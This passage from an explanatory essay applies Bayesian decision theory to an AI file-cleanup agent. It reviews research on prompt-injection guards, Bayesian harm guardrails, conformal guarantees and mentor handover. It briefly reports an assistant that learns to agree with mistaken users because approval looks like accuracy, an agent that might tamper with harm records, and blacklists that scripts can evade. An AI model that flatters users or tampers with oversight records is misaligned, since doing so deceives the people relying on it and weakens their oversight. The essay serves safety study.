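Pan and colleagues' guard cut successful attacks by 80% and Sun and colleagues' by 59%, but without a guard, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded in the first study, compared with 27.4% in the second. Some agents leave a guard even less to prevent. In Pan and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, only 0.18% of attacks succeeded against an unguarded Llama 3 70B, but the model also completed only 11% of its tasks, so it was probably too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions.

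The two papers' results are hard to compare even when they use the same benchmark. In Agent Security Bench tests without a guard, indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.1 27% of the time in one paper and against GPT-5.2 63% of the time in the other. The newer model may be more vulnerable, but differences in the set-up could also explain much of the gap.

A designer can measure how a guard performs on their own agent by letting it record alarms without intervening while someone checks how each job turned out. If harmful jobs are rare, this trial will estimate the guard's false-alarm rate much more precisely than the share of harmful jobs it catches. After 1,000 jobs, a false-alarm rate of 5% would have a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. If one job in a hundred is harmful, the trial would include only about ten harmful jobs. If the guard caught eight of them, its estimated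 catch rate of 80% would have a typical error of about 13 points.

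## When the probabilities or the model are wrong

Many probabilities in a Bayesian network are estimated from only a few cases. More data would improve those estimates, but it wouldn't add a missing variable to the graph, such as the virus scanner that the first directory network left out, or a kind of harm that nobody had listed. Wrong probabilities, a wrong structure and an incomplete list of outcomes are separate errors, and correcting one usually does little to correct the others.

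### How far a number can be off

A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to a decision and checks whether the choice changes. If the log shows no reads, the agent puts the probability of need at 1.16% and deletes the directory. The table shows how far each input can change, with the others held fixed, before archiving becomes better than deleting.

| Input | Value used | Archiving is better if it is |
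|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that someone needs the directory | 5% | above 10.3% |
| Needed directories whose logs show no reads | 20% | above 44% |
| Unneeded directories whose logs show no reads | 90% | below 41% |
| Backups that work | 90% | below 75% |
| Penalty for permanent loss | 1,000 | above 2,395 |

Each of the first three changes multiplies the odds of need by about 2.2, so the riskiest number is the one the designer knows least well. Unneeded directories are plentiful, so a designer who counts how many have logs with no reads is unlikely to get 90% if the true figure is 41%. But a 5% prior copied from another server could easily be wrong by a factor of three. With a prior of 15%, the probability of need after a log with no reads is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.765), or 3.8%. Deletion is then worth 4.53 points and archiving 6.06, so the agent should archive.

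Varying one number at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. The probability of need would be 1.9% if the prior were 8%, and 1.7% if 30% of needed directories had no reads. With either error alone, the agent would still delete. With both, the probability would be 2.8% and the agent should archive.

An overcautious prior also loses points. An agent that assumes 5% when the truth is 15% loses 1.53 points on each directory without reads. One that assumes 15% when the truth is 5% loses 1.61.

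### Choosing with a range of priors

A designer who can't defend a single prior can give the agent a set of them, such as every value between 2% and 15%. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the standard rule for this in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). The agent calculates each action's expected utility under every prior in the set and picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest.

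| Action | Prior of 2% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 15% (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 9.35 | 8.32 | 4.53 |
| Archive first | 6.89 | 6.71 | 6.06 |
| Ask the owner | 5.95 | 5.88 | 5.62 |

Archiving has the best worst case, so the agent chooses it. This rule responds to evidence, unlike worst-case methods that use no priors. Before opening the log, the same agent would have asked the owner instead.

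Such caution can be excessive, because the agent behaves as if the prior were certainly 15%. If the designer considers 2%, 5% and 15% equally likely, the average prior is 7.3%, and deletion beats archiving, 7.49 to 6.57. The least plausible prior in the set can also determine the choice. If the set goes up to 50%, the agent asks about every directory. If it goes up to 100%, the agent leaves every directory alone, and no log could change that, because Bayes' rule can't lower a prior of 100%.

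Defenders of the rule can reply that the range should come from evidence and narrow as evidence accumulates. If 10 of 200 old directories turned out to be needed, a plausible range for the prior would be about 3% to 9%. Even at 9%, deletion scores 6.88 and archiving 6.46, so an agent following the rule would now delete.

The designer can also keep the wide range of priors and choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an action falls short of the best one under a given prior. The maximum is 1.53 points for deleting, 2.46 for archiving and 3.39 for asking, so the agent would delete. This rule counts missed gains as heavily as losses, so maximin better suits an owner who mainly fears a bad result.

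### When the structure is wrong

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as misspecified if no setting of its numbers can match the true process. Without a variable for virus scans, the directory network gives every directory with reads the same probability of need, whether or not a scan ran. More accurate probability tables can't fix this.

A wrong model structure can also make an otherwise harmless wrong number harmful. *2-Step Agent* (2026) simulates a Bayesian decision maker who learns about a treatment from a prediction tool. One mistaken prior belief had no effect when the tool's statistical model had the right form. When that model lacked a constant term, the same belief could lead to harmful treatment decisions. Another mistaken belief made the decision maker more confident in false estimates of the treatment's effect, but caused harm only once the belief fell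 below the threshold for treating, just as an error in the directory's prior matters only past 10.3%.

Learning from experience may not correct a wrong structure. As data accumulate, a Bayesian agent settles on whichever of its models best fits the data it has seen, even if all of them are wrong, and its own actions determine what it sees. Suppose the cleanup agent believes that someone needs every directory that gets read. It leaves all those directories alone without asking, so it never discovers that virus scans account for most of these cases.

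Xu and colleagues adapt a concept from economics to find which behaviours can persist in this way. They start with every possible action and repeatedly remove those that no belief learned from the remaining actions could justify. Any behaviour the agent settles into must be among the actions left when no more can be removed. In one of their cases, an assistant's model doesn't distinguish approval from accuracy. When the assistant agrees with a mistaken user, the user approves, and the assistant takes the approval as evidence that its answer was right. A larger reward for accuracy may not help if the model doesn't represent accuracy separately from approval.

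Reported experiments with six families of language models matched the theory's predictions. The theory assumes that the environment does not change and that the agent's beliefs converge on the best-fitting models. These assumptions hold only loosely for a deployed language model.

### The most worrying plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a guardrail that works when nobody knows which model is right. They assume that one of several competing theories is true and that each gives a prediction of the danger. The average of these predictions may understate the danger if the true theory carries little weight in the average. The highest prediction can't understate it, but it may come from a very implausible theory. The guardrail therefore uses the highest prediction among theories that remain plausible.

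A theory here is a complete probability model of what the agent may observe. Each theory has a prior and a posterior, and gives a probability of harm for a proposed action. The invented theories below are about a directory with no reads, where harm means deleting a directory that is needed.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The log records nearly all use | 90% | 0.5% |
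| Some programs read files without leaving a trace | 8% | 3% |
| The files are for accounts that someone opens once a year | 2% | 40% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 1.5%. An agent with a limit of 2.5% would delete the directory.

Bengio and colleagues' first bound uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. The products are 0.45%, 0.24% and 0.8%, the highest being for the accounts theory, so the bound puts the risk at 40%. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed process, then after enough data this estimate will never be below the true risk, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

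Their second bound allows the data to change as the agent's behaviour changes. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. With α at 50%, it keeps only the first theory and estimates 0.5%, which is less than the plain average. With α at 5%, it keeps the first two and estimates 3%. With α at 1%, it keeps all three and estimates 40%.

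The guardrail's estimate can't be too low as long as the true theory stays in its set. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, so setting α below that product keeps the true theory in the set at every step with at least that probability. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 10% and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%.

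The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, which is hard to check because nobody knows which theory is true. If the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior converges on the theories that best fit the observations. The first bound then applies to the risk calculated from those theories, which may be lower than the real risk. The proofs also assume exact posteriors, which would be very hard to compute for any realistic set of theories.

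Harm can also occur without anyone recording it. The theories "harm happened" and "someone recorded harm" make the same predictions until the recording fails, so no earlier data can separate them. For the cleanup agent, the two events might be a lost directory and a complaint about one. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set. If the designer also counts tampering with the records as harm, the agent can then avoid even the first instance of tampering.

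### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, a standard test named after slot machines. In each episode, the agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Every action has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list sets which of them pay. The reward is the number of paying features plus random noise. If the reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the agent dies, so the most profitable actions are the most dangerous.

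The agent starts by giving equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists and learns from its rewards. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a set threshold, and the episode ends if the guardrail blocks every action. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four ways of estimating the risk.

- **The true list.** A guardrail that secretly knew the list allowed almost no deaths when the threshold was low, but many at a threshold of 10%. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times in a row would die in 93% of episodes.
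- **The average over theories.** This also prevented deaths at low thresholds. At higher ones, deaths were frequent and the reward was generally lower than with the true list.
- **The first bound.** It was very conservative, with few deaths and little reward, although the data didn't meet its assumption of independence.
- **The second bound.** With α near 0, it blocked almost everything. With α near 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. In between, it performed much like the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, sometimes the reverse.

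For 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.005%, which is well within the range where the agent can do very little. The settings that allowed useful work did not have this guarantee.

The researchers also measured how often the second bound's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With a large α, this happened far more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low. A guardrail can therefore overestimate risk most of the time and still underestimate it for more dangerous actions. The agent's theories always included the true list, so the experiment didn't test what happens when they don't.

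Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including how to limit overcaution, how to find the cautious theory quickly while the agent runs, and how to prevent an agent from exploiting errors in a learned risk estimate.

### From a guardrail to an honest predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) expanded the idea into a proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. The system keeps a posterior over competing theories, favouring simple ones that fit the data, to guard against overconfidence. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as increasing a system's intelligence while limiting its goals and its means of acting.

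Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) followed with a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training a predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior, without ever rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. The training data would record most text as "someone claimed X" rather than "X is true". A guardrail would withhold an answer if releasing it, rather than saying nothing, would raise the predicted log odds of harm by at least a set threshold.

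This measure is highly sensitive to rare harms. An action that raises the probability of a loss from 0.01% to 0.116% increases the log odds by 2.45, while a rise from 30% to 35% increases them by only 0.23. A threshold of 1 would therefore block the first action and allow the second, although the second adds far more risk in absolute terms.

The central theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Suppose that, among randomly initialised predictors with the same training error, at most one in a billion is dangerous, and that training raises this share by at most a factor of 1,000. The probability that training produces a dangerous one is then at most one in a million. The paper argues that both the initial share and the factor should be small but doesn't measure them.

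The 2024 bounds apply to risk under the true theory, whereas the 2026 argument uses risk under the posterior, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data fail to reveal. The 2026 argument also covers only harms that require many coordinated errors and explicitly excludes honest mistakes, but a cleanup agent can lose the only copy of a directory through one such mistake. Finally, saying nothing is the safe option in the argument, but it isn't safe when a full disk is about to stop a database.

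Even a well-trained predictor may be overconfident about rare queries, so Bengio and colleagues suggest a safety margin. If estimates could be wrong by 1 percentage point, the cleanup agent should delete only when its estimate is below 1.5%, so an estimate of 1.16% would still allow deletion. If they could be wrong by 1.5 points, 1.16% would be too high.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, acknowledges that its case rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee. It proposes experiments to test those assumptions, and says that extensions to systems that act are current research. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that any proof of safety depends on a model of the world. Ordinary software can check each step of such a proof, but a valid proof about a server without virus scanners doesn't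 apply to a server that has them.

### Outcomes nobody listed

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which gave a classic justification of expected utility, the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the theory with a cook making an omelette. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage called such a simplified problem a small world. He thought it absurd to plan a whole life in one calculation, but he had no general rules for choosing a small world and considered it a matter of judgement.

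The small-world model of the directory gives deletion a score of 10 whenever nobody needs the files, but it leaves out the possibility that a court has ordered the company to keep them. Deleting them would then be an offence, and the agent could not learn this from the log, which would show only that nobody uses the files.

Economists distinguish being unaware of a possibility from considering it improbable. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, propose that when an agent discovers a new possibility, it should reduce the probabilities of the old ones in equal proportion. If the court order gets 2%, "someone needs it" falls from 5% to 4.9% and "nobody needs it" from 95% to 93.1%. The rule provides no way to choose the 2%, and it applies only after the discovery.

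One precaution is to add a catch-all variable for "something else". Suppose that in that case deletion loses 1,000 points, while archiving loses no more than it would if someone needed the directory. If the log shows no reads, a 0.17% probability of "something else" is enough to make archiving better than deleting. If deletion would lose 10,000 points, 0.016% is enough. The designer has to invent both the probability and the loss, so the catch-all can justify almost any amount of caution.

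The catch-all "something else" is more useful for recognising evidence that fits none of the listed explanations. Suppose the log shows 40,000 reads in one minute. The known causes produce such a log once in 100,000 cases, and the designer guesses that "something else" would produce it once in 100. Even if the prior for "something else" is only 0.1%, its probability rises to about 50%, and the agent should stop and get help. The catch-all can't detect the court order, though, because the files it covers look like any other abandoned directory.

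Blocking a list of dangerous actions doesn't solve the problem either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour, since infinitely many programs behave that way. For example, a blacklist that blocks the usual delete command may still allow a script that overwrites each file with zeros. The paper also proves that no automatic guardrail can block all dangerous programs without blocking some harmless ones. If blocking harmless programs is acceptable, a guardrail can block all the dangerous ones, for example by allowing only a short list of commands that people have checked.

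Research on deep uncertainty covers cases where people don't know, or can't agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) recommends testing each option in many different scenarios and looking for one that does acceptably in nearly all of them. Archiving does well by this standard because a copy survives whichever harm the designer forgot, but it would fail if the law required the company to erase the data.

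### Treating novelty as a warning

An agent can be cautious about unlisted harms if it treats anything new as a sign of danger. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it could lose much more than it gains by trying a new scheme. If the value it expects falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, takes over.

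If the agent assigns probability q to lasting disaster, it expects a value of at most 1 − (L + 1)q. When L is 999, a q of 0.2% is enough for the agent to call in the mentor.

A moment is novel if a short program reading the history could stop exactly there, for example at "the first time anyone deletes an encryption key". The agent's prior includes every computable environment, so it always gives some weight to one in which disaster follows that moment, without anyone having to list the event in advance. The weight is larger when the program is shorter. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent never triggers a simple event before a mentor has done so. The L required doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event.

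Unlike maximin over several priors, the agent has a single prior and maximises an ordinary average. It asks for help less and less often, because the expected number of safety handovers has a fixed limit and the chance of starting a random practice session with a mentor falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. Nobody can compute the agent exactly, and the researchers haven't tested an approximation. The agent also avoids harmless novelty, which may include doing a job better than any mentor could, and it is only as safe as its mentors.

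### Too few disasters to learn from

Checking calibration means comparing stated probabilities with what happened, so it requires enough cases of the harm. A designer would need about 3,000 deletions without a permanent loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk of one is below 0.1% per deletion, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 0.001%.

It helps to check each step that leads to the harm separately. A thousand deletions made after the logs showed no reads would include about 12 needed directories, and the designer can test backups as often as necessary. But multiplying the two rates to estimate the rate of loss assumes that backups fail no more often for needed directories than for others, and there are too few actual losses to confirm that.

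The mathematician Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal methods, which give a guarantee without relying on the model's probabilities. Suppose a model has assigned risk scores to 99 directories that turned out to be needed, and the agent deletes a new directory only if its score is lower than all 99. If the new directory is also needed and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the agent has at most a 1% chance of deleting it. This holds even if the scores are random, but the agent would then delete only 1% of the unneeded directories too.

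The lowest miss rate this method can guarantee depends on how many needed directories are in the data. With ten, it is 1 in 11, or 9.1%. With 99, it is 1%. If 5% of old directories are needed, finding 99 of them takes about 2,000 directories, and guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% would take about 20,000.

The 1% is also an average. If one in ten needed directories contains payroll records, the agent could delete 10% of the payroll directories and none of the others and still meet the guarantee. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities. This fails if the company changes its software between calibration and deletion.

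Researchers have partly relaxed that assumption. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reweights the old cases, which works if the designer knows how the mix of cases has changed and the link between features and outcomes has stayed the same. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts the threshold after each result to keep the long-run error rate near the target, so the agent becomes more careful only after it has made mistakes and detected them.

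### Shift caused by the agent's own choices

An agent can break exchangeability by choosing which cases to act on, even if nothing else on the server changes. Suppose every directory in a group has a 3% chance of being needed, and a noisy model estimates 1%, 3% or 5% equally often. The estimates are right on average, but the agent deletes only when the estimate is below 2.5%, so every directory it deletes has an estimate of 1% and a true probability of 3%. It expects 8.55 points from each deletion but gets an average of 5.65, less than the 6.25 it would get from archiving. Oil companies bidding for leases had the same problem, because the winning bids were the ones that overestimated a lease's value.

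The agent's own deletions can also make its prior out of date. Of 10,000 old directories, it deletes the 8,650 that show no reads in the log, and someone needs 29.6% of the remaining 1,350. Suppose the owners never answer the agent's questions, and the server later starts a new log that is as informative as the first and independent of it. If a directory shows no reads in the new log, an agent that still uses the 5% prior calculates a 1.16% probability that someone needs it and deletes it. The correct probability is 8.6%, and deletion would lose 2.4 points on average.

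In both cases, the model would have passed a check on a random sample of old directories, but the agent doesn't act on a random sample. Bengio and colleagues' second bound from 2024 allows for data that shift with the agent's behaviour, but it holds only if the true theory is on the list. Conformal methods don't have that requirement, but the basic ones don't allow for the shift.

A designer can also have the agent ask the owner about a random 2% of the directories it would otherwise delete. Asking scores about 2.4 points less than deleting, which averages to a loss of 0.05 points per directory without reads. Among 8,650 such directories, the agent would ask about 173 and find about two that someone needs. If the true rate of needed directories were 3% instead of 1.16%, it would find about five, but that difference could easily be due to chance.
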